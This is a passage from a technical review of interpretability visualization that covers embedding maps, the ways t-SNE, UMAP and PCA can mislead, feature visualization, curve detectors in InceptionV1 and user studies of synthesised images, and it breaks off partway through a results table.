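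Visual analytics papers on other subjects rely on similar evidence. For 22 of the 30 systems that Wu and colleagues found at the 2021 conference, researchers observed people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants per study. Twelve papers described what a hypothetical user might do. Three reported controlled experiments comparing the system with another tool, and only one of those measured how well people performed their tasks.

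### The defence: supporting human reasoning

Visualization researchers reply that they aim to support human reasoning, and that critics often ask for the wrong kind of proof. Brath and colleagues argue that interactive visualization suits open-ended problems that are hard to state mathematically. Analysts may form a more precise hypothesis to test later, but they rarely use the visualization itself to confirm one.

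Wu and colleagues collected 36 common criticisms from 24 researchers who build these systems, then asked 17 researchers how they would answer them. The interviewees agreed that controlled experiments would be convincing, but many saw obstacles. There is often no fair alternative to compare with and no standard set of tasks, and other teams' systems may be unavailable. Case studies also show how a complicated tool performs in real work, which a short laboratory task may not. Still, two interviewees said that "usage scenarios are not evaluation", and another warned that positive feedback "might be cherry-picked".

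The defence works well for LSTMVis, because Strobelt and colleagues treated the matching phrases as a clue and checked them elsewhere. It doesn't support the claim that a system improves networks, which was the aim of most papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample. Experiments are also still needed, because support for reasoning can be measured. Researchers could plant known faults in several networks and compare how many of the faults people find with the system and with their usual methods.

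### From image channels to chat assistants

ChannelExplorer, a 2026 system by Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, still focuses on image networks, but it includes a kind of test that earlier systems often lacked. It ranks the channels of a layer by how differently they respond to different classes. The lowest-ranked channels often responded to the borders and corners of images. When Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed up to 74% of the channels in one layer of InceptionV3, the network's score on 50,000 images fell only from 0.500 to 0.498.

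This ablation shows that the network can do without most of the layer, but not that the ranking found the right channels to remove. Testing the ranking would require removing the same number of channels at random and comparing the results. The study of nine graduate students, who used the tool to pick out channels that seemed unhelpful, has the same problem. Removing the channels they chose left performance unchanged, but removing almost any small set might have done the same, since the network can do without most of the layer. The finding that one cluster of pictures labelled "tiger cat" contained tigers is easier to accept, because anyone can confirm it by looking at the pictures.

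ChannelExplorer is poorly suited to transformers, and much of the newer work has moved to language models. AttentionViz, for instance, plots the vectors from which a transformer computes its attention. Several systems work with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents a browser for very large dictionaries that lets users start with broad families of features and zoom in. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues show only features related to chosen concepts, partly because a UMAP plot of all the features can misrepresent which ones are neighbours.

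*ConceptViz* (2025) comes closest to what La Rosa and colleagues asked for. The user describes a concept in ordinary words, and the system finds features whose written explanations resemble the description. These explanations may be wrong, so the user can check which words activate a feature, then steer the model with it and see whether the output changes as expected. ConceptViz has a view for such interventions, whereas LSTMVis users had to leave the tool to test a hypothesis.

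KnowThyself (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a chat assistant that passes questions about a language model to existing interpretability tools, so the user doesn't need to operate the views. In one example, a user asks how Llama 2 "attends across tokens" for the word "she". The assistant makes up a sentence about a woman called Maria who goes to the library, runs a tool that draws the attention between the words in it, and explains the picture. In a second example, the user asks about gender bias, and the assistant runs a set of test prompts and summarises the scores. Prasai and colleagues report these two uses but no evaluation. The assistant makes interpretability tools available to people who can't write code, but in the first example it also chose the only sentence the user saw and wrote the interpretation.

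## Maps of embeddings, from the Embedding Projector to t-SNE's false clusters

Several of the systems in the previous section include a scatter plot in which nearby points are supposed to be similar. Google's Embedding Projector, a web tool from 2016, is built around such a plot. It displays embeddings of words, images, songs or anything else a network turns into vectors.

In *Embedding Projector* (2016), Smilkov, Reif and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about how they worked with embeddings. The interviewees wanted to look up a point's nearest neighbours, see the overall shape of the data and its large clusters, and find meaningful directions. Someone building a music recommender, for instance, might check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not a song from *Frozen*.

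Clicking on a point lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. The Projector offers PCA and t-SNE, in two or three dimensions, for viewing the overall shape of an embedding. Users can isolate a group of points and run either method on it alone, or bookmark a view to share with colleagues.

To look for a meaningful direction, the user types two searches. The Projector averages the vectors that match each search and uses the difference between the averages as an axis:

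$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} x_j$$

The position of a vector $x$ along this axis is proportional to $v \cdot x$. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues tried it on phrases from Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting email replies, and found "a surprisingly regular relationship" between phrases ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks.

An axis made in this way can separate two groups that don't really differ. Suppose we draw two groups of 50 points at random from the same round cloud in 500 dimensions. By chance, their averages differ a little in every dimension, and the axis combines all these small differences. Along it, the two averages lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 500/50} \approx 4.5$ standard deviations apart, so the groups barely overlap. If we instead compute the axis from some of the points and plot only the others, a separation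 that arose by chance disappears.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each point $i$, it computes how likely every other point $j$ is to count as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

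The width $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. If three other points lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4, then $\sigma_i = 1$ gives them probabilities of 82%, 18% and 0.05%, while $\sigma_i = 2$ gives 54%, 37% and 8%.

Users don't choose these widths directly. They choose the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have, and t-SNE finds the width that produces it:

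$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

A point that gives equal probability to 30 others has a perplexity of 30. In the example with three points, doubling $\sigma_i$ raises the perplexity from 1.6 to 2.5. Since $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ can differ, t-SNE combines them into one value for the pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.

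It then gives every point a position $y_i$ on the plane and computes a matching value from the distances there:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This formula has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential above. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for all the points that can lie at a moderate distance from one point in a high-dimensional space. The heavy tail pushes these points outwards. If we ignore the normalising sums, distances of 1, 2 and 4 in the original space (with $\sigma_i = 1$) become about 0.8, 2.5 and 55 on the plane.

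Finally, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of values, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Neighbours that end up far apart on the map add a lot to this sum, while distant points that end up close together add little. The points can settle into many different arrangements, so the result may depend on where they start.

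UMAP, which appeared in 2018, begins by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Each link gets a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and UMAP looks for a layout whose own weights $u_{ij}$ match. Its measure of mismatch is the *cross-entropy*, which is the following sum plus a constant:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{u_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-u_{ij}}\right]$$

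The second term penalises points that are close together on the map but aren't neighbours in the data. UMAP also treats each pair separately, whereas in t-SNE the probabilities of all pairs must sum to 1.

### A shared language inside a translation model

Google's translation researchers used the Embedding Projector to look for a representation of meaning that several languages might share. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on several language pairs each. A token at the start of each input specified the target language. One network learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. It could also translate between Japanese and Korean, although its training data contained no such pairs. This is called *zero-shot* translation.

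They took 74 sentences available in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two. At every step of a translation, the network computes a *context vector*, a weighted sum of its activations for the source sentence, and uses it to produce the next piece of text. The 444 translations produced 9,978 of these vectors. They used t-SNE to arrange the vectors in three dimensions and gave each meaning its own colour. Clusters of a single colour appeared. One cluster contained translations from all three source languages of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere.

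Johnson and colleagues called this "strong visual evidence of a shared representation" and concluded that their models learn a form of *interlingua*, a representation of meaning that does not depend on the language. The evidence rests on which points are neighbours, and t-SNE preserves neighbours fairly well. But some of the clustering was bound to happen, because the English and Korean translations of one Japanese sentence start from almost the same input. The mixing of source languages is better evidence, although the close-up shows it for only one cluster. The sentence in that cluster also contains the figures 10km and 50km, which may look much the same in all three languages.

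The map of another model was less tidy. The model had learned to translate from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, and the researchers had it translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish. Many of these zero-shot translations formed a large, separate region on the map, and those that did tended to have lower BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

To test this link, they compared each zero-shot translation with the same translation from a language pair the model had been trained on. They stretched the two sequences of context vectors to the same length $m$ and averaged the distances between corresponding vectors:

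$$\text{dissimilarity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \left\lVert \gamma_1\!\left(\tfrac{i}{m-1}\right)-\gamma_2\!\left(\tfrac{i}{m-1}\right)\right\rVert$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the two sequences, with straight lines filling the gaps between vectors. The distance had a correlation of −0.42 with BLEU, so translations with more unusual vectors were generally worse. It accounts for about 18% of the variation in quality. This is stronger evidence than the map because it uses the original 1,024 dimensions. But the unusual vectors may not cause the bad translations, since hard sentences might produce both. Patching the context vectors from the trained direction into a poor zero-shot translation would show whether they improve it.

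Johnson and colleagues did try a different intervention, replacing the target-language token with a weighted mixture of the Japanese and Korean tokens. The output mostly switched between the languages at around equal weights, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. This experiment tests how the model chooses its output language, so it doesn't settle whether Japanese and Korean sentences share a representation.

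### Sizes, gaps and clusters that mislead

Two of the Projector's designers also warned against misreading t-SNE maps. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an interactive article in *Distill*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on data whose structure they already knew. One data set had two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, but t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This happens because if all the distances within a cluster grow tenfold, $\sigma_i$ must also grow tenfold to reach the chosen perplexity, so the probabilities stay the same.

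The gaps between clusters can be just as misleading. In one test, three clusters had 50 points each, and one pair was five times as far apart as another. t-SNE showed this arrangement well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result.

They also drew 500 points at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic clumps. An analyst adjusting the perplexity to bring out structure could easily have stopped there and reported the clumps as real clusters.

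*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that false clusters can appear even at sensible settings, not just at unusually low perplexities such as 2. Earlier proofs had established that t-SNE draws clear clusters when the data contain them. Bergam and colleagues proved that the converse is false, so clear clusters on the map do not imply clear clusters in the data.

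Their main argument is short. Add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between points, and the neighbour probabilities do not change, because the constant cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 5 apart. A common measure of clustering is the *silhouette score*, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, the distances become 31.6 and 32.0, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.01. The possible t-SNE maps stay exactly the same even though the clusters have almost vanished.

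Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset from genetic measurements of 2,638 cells. It kept the order of every point's neighbours and changed only how much nearer one neighbour was than another, yet its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the real data. A t-SNE map therefore can't show how strong a cluster is. It can still be useful for spotting groups, and because t-SNE ignores a constant added to all distances, it may help to filter out noise.

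They could also make real clusters disappear. They took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly, and added a single point at the average of all the others. The two clusters then merged on the map. In so many dimensions, almost every point is nearer to the overall average than to any other point (about 45 units against 63, if each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the clusters are not far apart), so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. In embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 such points halved the map's silhouette score.

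t-SNE also tends to hide outliers by placing them among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large data sets, however extreme an outlier is, the gap between it and the other points on a t-SNE map can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of those other points (or 3.3 units, if they are less than one unit across). In their experiments, UMAP showed some of the same faults, though adding a single point damaged its maps less.

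### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA has no perplexity to adjust and gives the same result every time, but it can also produce misleading patterns, especially when the points come in a sequence. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) examines PCA plots of the path a network's weights take during training. These paths often look smooth and simple.

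They compared them with a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

For a long walk of $n$ steps in a much larger number of dimensions, the coordinate along the $k$-th principal component approaches a cosine, and its share of the variance has a fixed value:

$$\text{coordinate}_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

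The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the first two for 76%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. Plotting one cosine against another gives a *Lissajous curve*, which for the first two components is a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The walk seems to move steadily from left to right, going down the page for the first half of its steps and back up for the second (or the reverse), although nothing special happened at the halfway point.

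Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the training of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. The training paths strongly resembled a random walk, except that the first principal component accounted for more of the variance, which suggests that training also drifted in a consistent direction. A smooth curve with most of its variance in two components is therefore poor evidence that training followed a simple route.

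Smoothness causes this, in random walks and in other data. Positions close together in a walk are similar because they share most of their steps, and the similarity fades as the gap grows. In 2023, Maxwell Shinn described "phantom oscillations" that PCA produces from smooth signals and from signals shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss the danger this poses for neuroscience, where both kinds of signal are common.

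*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped pulse $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ is early by a small amount $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

$$z(t+\tau_i) \approx z(t) + \tau_i\,z'(t)$$

PCA can then find one component that resembles the pulse and another that resembles its slope $z'$, which rises above zero and then falls below it. A researcher might mistake this for an oscillation, although each neuron produced only one pulse.

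It is easy to make the same mistake with transformers, because each layer adds to the residual stream much as each step adds to a random walk. In the blog post *The purposeful drunkard*, a researcher recalls seeing plots of activations across layers that people interpreted as two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers, though random walks produce the same picture. The researcher had made a similar mistake about a different process and recognised it only after plotting a random walk.

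Some of these curves do reflect real order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the curves that embeddings of years should form if the statistical association between two years in text fades exponentially with the time between them. The predictions agree well with word embeddings and with the internal representations of language models. A smooth curve of years can therefore mean that the model has learned their order, but a bend in it need not mean that anything changed in that year. Researchers need other evidence to interpret a bend. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats a trend in its PCA plots of training as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar data showed the same trend.

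### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution is to draw the map several times. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend comparing different perplexities, and they also compared repeated runs at the same perplexity. For points along a knotted loop, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave two circles and three broken loops, while five runs at 50 looked identical. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee an accurate map, however. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some maps are extremely stable while they overfit noise. It recommends showing viewers how much a map varies between runs, so that they don't mistake one version for the truth.

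In their 2019 guide to using t-SNE on single-cell data, Dmitry Kobak and Philipp Berens recommend starting the points from their PCA positions instead of at random. This preserves more of the overall arrangement and makes the result easier to reproduce. It doesn't prevent exaggerated clusters, because the real data and the impostor dataset have the same set of possible final maps.

Distortion measures compare the map with the original vectors. One of them counts how many of a point's nearest neighbours on the map are also its nearest neighbours in the data, so a point that keeps 7 out of 10 scores 70%. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) extend t-SNE and similar methods to give a position for any possible input, then look for places where the position jumps. They found that one kind of jump exaggerates the separation between clusters and another creates false local structure, and they offer a diagnostic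 score for individual points. Computing the silhouette score on the original vectors would detect the impostor, but counting neighbours would not, because the impostor has exactly the same neighbours as the real data.

These warnings have had little effect on practice. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used dimensionality reduction. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP to judge distances between clusters, their density or how well classes separate, all of which PCA shows more faithfully. This continued in papers published after the *Distill* article. Three of the 12 practitioners interviewed for the paper said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method.

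Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but the claim about outliers conflicts with the proof by Bergam and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues rely partly on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, and the two groups of researchers may define outliers differently. A point between clusters can stand out on a t-SNE map, but PCA is the safer choice for finding points extremely far from everything else, as in the fraud data.

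Misreadings also matter outside machine learning. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* recounts how a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. Its well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method, and the plot included no warning about this.

The tools have become faster and easier to use. Embedding Atlas, which Apple released as open-source software in 2025, can draw millions of points in a browser, often using UMAP to position them, and labels the clusters automatically. Users can search for a point's nearest neighbours and filter the map by other properties of the data. The labels save a lot of work, but they can make an accidental clump look like a real category, so users still need to check the clusters against the original vectors.

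## Images synthesised to excite a unit

Researchers can use *feature visualization*, also called *activation maximization*, to find out what in a photograph makes a particular unit respond, which a map of embeddings does not show. They start from an image of random noise and change its pixels a little at a time to raise the unit's activation. After enough steps, the noise often turns into a recognisable pattern, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's face.

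These images helped persuade many researchers that single units detect things people can name. The claim is well supported for curve detectors, a small family of units, because researchers also tested it in several other ways. Experiments on other units found that people learn at least as much from ordinary photographs as from synthesised images, and that a network can process the two very differently.

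### Climbing the gradient

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, but feature visualization leaves the weights alone and changes the image $x$. At each step, it computes how the unit's activation $f(x)$ depends on every pixel, then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that this procedure looks for a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different images.

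The second unit of the small network from the first section computes $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At the input (0.7, 0.6), its activation is 0.3 and the gradient is (1, 1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.7), where the activation is 0.5. If the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, repeated steps end at (1, 1). Starting from (0.2, 0.3), the input never changes, because the unit outputs zero there and at all nearby points, which makes the gradient zero. The same procedure applied to the first unit, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, also leads to (1, 1). The two units therefore get the same synthesised input, although $h_1$ responds when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and $h_2$ does not.

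In an image network, $f$ can be a channel's activation at one position, its average activation over the whole image, or the network's score for a class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports better images from maximising this score than from maximising the class's probability. One explanation is that an image can raise the probability of "dog" just by containing less evidence for other classes.

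### Why the raw images look like noise

Without further constraints, the climb produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly. These patterns are closely related to *adversarial examples*, images with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. If we raise each number by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, the sum rises by about 15. A person would hardly notice the difference in the image.

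The network's architecture also adds patterns to the image. Many layers slide their grid of weights along the image two pixels at a time. If the grid is three pixels wide, its successive positions along a row cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 4 and 6 only once. With equal weights, the gradient is twice as large at pixels 3 and 5 as at their neighbours, which produces stripes along a row and a checkerboard in two dimensions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation for the noise, which they say they do not fully understand.

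Most of the progress in feature visualization came from *regularisation*, which means steering the climb towards more natural images. The most direct method subtracts a penalty from the activation. *SALVE* (2025), which synthesises images for the features of a sparse autoencoder, maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda_1 \lVert x\rVert^2 - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, *total variation*, discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. One version sums the squared differences, so a row of pixels with alternating values (0, 1, 0, 1) has a penalty of 3, a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) has a penalty of 1, and a gradual ramp (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) has a penalty of 1/3. Total variation suppresses noise, but it also discourages the sharp edges that many units detect. Blurring the image after every step has much the same advantage and drawback.

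Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. Suppose a unit's weights along a row alternate between +1 and −1, and the image has matching stripes one pixel wide. Shifting the image by one pixel puts every light stripe on a negative weight, so the unit's sum drops from its highest value to its lowest. Over many random shifts, the stripes do not grow. A broad curve looks almost the same after a one-pixel shift, so it keeps growing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

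They also changed how the algorithm stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine waves for detail. In this *Fourier parametrisation*, the amplitude of wave $k$ is $a_k = s_k z_k$, where $s_k$ is a fixed scale and the algorithm adjusts only $z_k$. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the amplitude by

$$\Delta a_k = \eta\, s_k^2\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

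Finer waves are weaker in photographs, so $s_k$ is set, like their strength, roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. With plain gradient steps, a wave ten times as fine then grows a hundred times more slowly for the same slope. This doesn't change which image excites the unit most, but gradient ascent reaches more natural-looking images first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined this method with the random transformations and ran it for 2,560 steps.

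The most realistic images come from *learned priors*. A researcher trains a second network $G$ to generate photographs from a vector $z$, then searches for the $z$ that maximises the unit's activation, $f(G(z))$. But a generator that has learned to draw whole dogs may draw one for a unit that responds only to fur, so it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

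### From single units to whole layers

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced activation maximization in 2009, using very little regularisation. They hoped the synthesised pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing" (quoted in Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *Don't trust your eyes*), but doubted that units in higher layers would still have a simple representation for larger images.

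In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google made the technique famous with *DeepDream*. DeepDream excites a whole layer instead of one unit, by maximising the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The slope of $h^2$ is $2h$, so a unit with an activation of 3 changes the image three times as strongly as a similar unit with an activation of 1. The patterns the layer already responds to therefore grow fastest, and a cloud that looks faintly like a dog turns into a dog. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) contrasts these pictures, which show what is "interesting to the network", with later pictures for single neurons that detect buttons, patches of cloth or buildings.

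Those later pictures appeared in the 2017 *Distill* article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The article's appendix shows every channel of InceptionV1. In an announcement with the same title, Google Research (2017) described a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

The article also showed that a single synthesised image can mislead. For one unit, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesised several images at once, optimising them to differ from each other as well as to excite the unit. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers revised their guess to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture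 like dog fur.

For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them.

If a feature can be spread over several units, researchers may need to synthesise images for directions (weighted combinations of units) instead of single units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that images for random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than images for single units. An interpretable image is therefore weak evidence that a unit or direction has a special role in the network.

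In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues used synthesised images to depict a whole layer in the *Activation Atlas*. They collected activation vectors from a million photographs, arranged them on a plane with dimensionality reduction and divided the plane into a grid. They then synthesised an image for the average vector in each cell. A viewer can zoom into the mosaic and see, for example, animals gradually give way to landscapes or buildings. Dimensionality reduction can distort the distances between vectors, and each small picture is only one image for an average of many vectors.

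### The evidence for curve detectors

The *Circuits* project set out to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 piece by piece in a series of *Distill* articles, which Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Thread*. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed three claims to guide the project: networks consist of understandable features that correspond to directions, the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the claims speculative and presented the curve detectors as a well-tested example of the first claim.

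The curve detectors are ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The network learned to detect curves while being trained only to classify photographs. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied these units in detail, partly because artificial curves are easy to draw.

When Olah and colleagues synthesised images to excite these units, they got curves every time, even when they rewarded the images for differing from one another. They argue that this establishes a causal link, because the optimisation adds only what makes the unit respond more. The method intervenes on the input, so it supports a claim about what excites the unit. But regularisation also shapes the image, and an image made for the highest possible activation might not be typical of those that excite the unit moderately.

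Cammarata, Goh and colleagues therefore examined photographs at all levels of activation, concentrating on one unit. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images as curves, imperfect curves, curves in a different orientation or unrelated images. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. However, the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. To account for both strength and frequency, the group multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurred. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation.

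That leaves a large remainder, which the group attributes to noisy images and labelling errors, because many of the supposedly unrelated images contained subtle curves. They found the curves by synthesising images from the previous layer's activations that had excited the unit. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on feature visualization, so it isn't independent support for that method.

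Photographs also have accidental associations. Many of those that excited the unit most showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks. The group ruled this out by drawing plain curves with different orientations, radii and colours. These drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The curves' colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners excited the units only partially, and the response grew as the group rounded off the corners.

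They also rotated photographs that excited one of the units. As that unit's activation faded, the unit for the next orientation became active, which suggests that the units detect rotated versions of the same shape.

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer feed, through positive weights arranged along a curve, into these units, which in turn feed into units for circles and spirals in later layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the curve detectors work. Its units responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained detectors did, across a range of radii and orientations.

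This evidence is strong because the methods have different weaknesses, since regularisation cannot influence a drawn curve, nor can clocks influence a hand-built network. It shows what excites the units and roughly how the network computes it. Researchers need to ablate the units and count the resulting mistakes to find out how much the network's classifications depend on them.

The drawn curves also showed that tiny changes in orientation or curvature, barely visible to a person, could change a unit's activation by several standard deviations. The ten units did not cover all orientations evenly, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues thought that "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations, helped fill the gaps.

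Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Some of the learned features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations those detectors had missed. One double-curve unit split mainly into two features for single curves and one for a double curve. When Gorton increased the penalty that limits the number of active features, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not a systematic test. They support the claim that the layer detects curves at many orientations, but suggest that part of this information is spread over several units.

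Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to study the curve detectors for a week but spent months on them. They argued that most units don't need this much work, because a synthesised image and photographs that excite the unit usually reveal its main function at a glance. Two experiments tested how much people learn from a quick look at such images.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If an image explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw two sets of reference images for a channel, one that excited it as much as possible and one that excited it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each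 extreme, excited the channel more.

In the first experiment, with 10 participants, the reference images were either images synthesised by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing.

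A second experiment, with 23 participants, tested some possible reasons why synthesised images had helped less than photographs. People familiar with image networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one exciting image per channel, accuracy was 64% with a synthesised image and 73% with a photograph. A separate comparison in the first experiment used channels chosen for being easy to interpret, which improved accuracy only slightly, and participants still did better with photographs.

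Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mostly want explanations of what networks do with natural images. Another limitation is that participants can choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a channel responds to grass and its reference photographs all show cows in meadows, a participant who decides that it detects cows will still tend to choose the right photograph. The task is therefore a poor test of the supposed advantage of synthesised images, which is that they separate a cause from whatever usually accompanies it.

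In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more.

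The experiment included 323 online participants, with 50 assigned to each of five kinds of reference images. Besides synthesised images and photographs, there was a mixture of the two, a set of photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and a condition with no reference images. The main results of the two studies were:

| Reference images | Choosing the exciting photograph | Predicting the effect of covering a patch |
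|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
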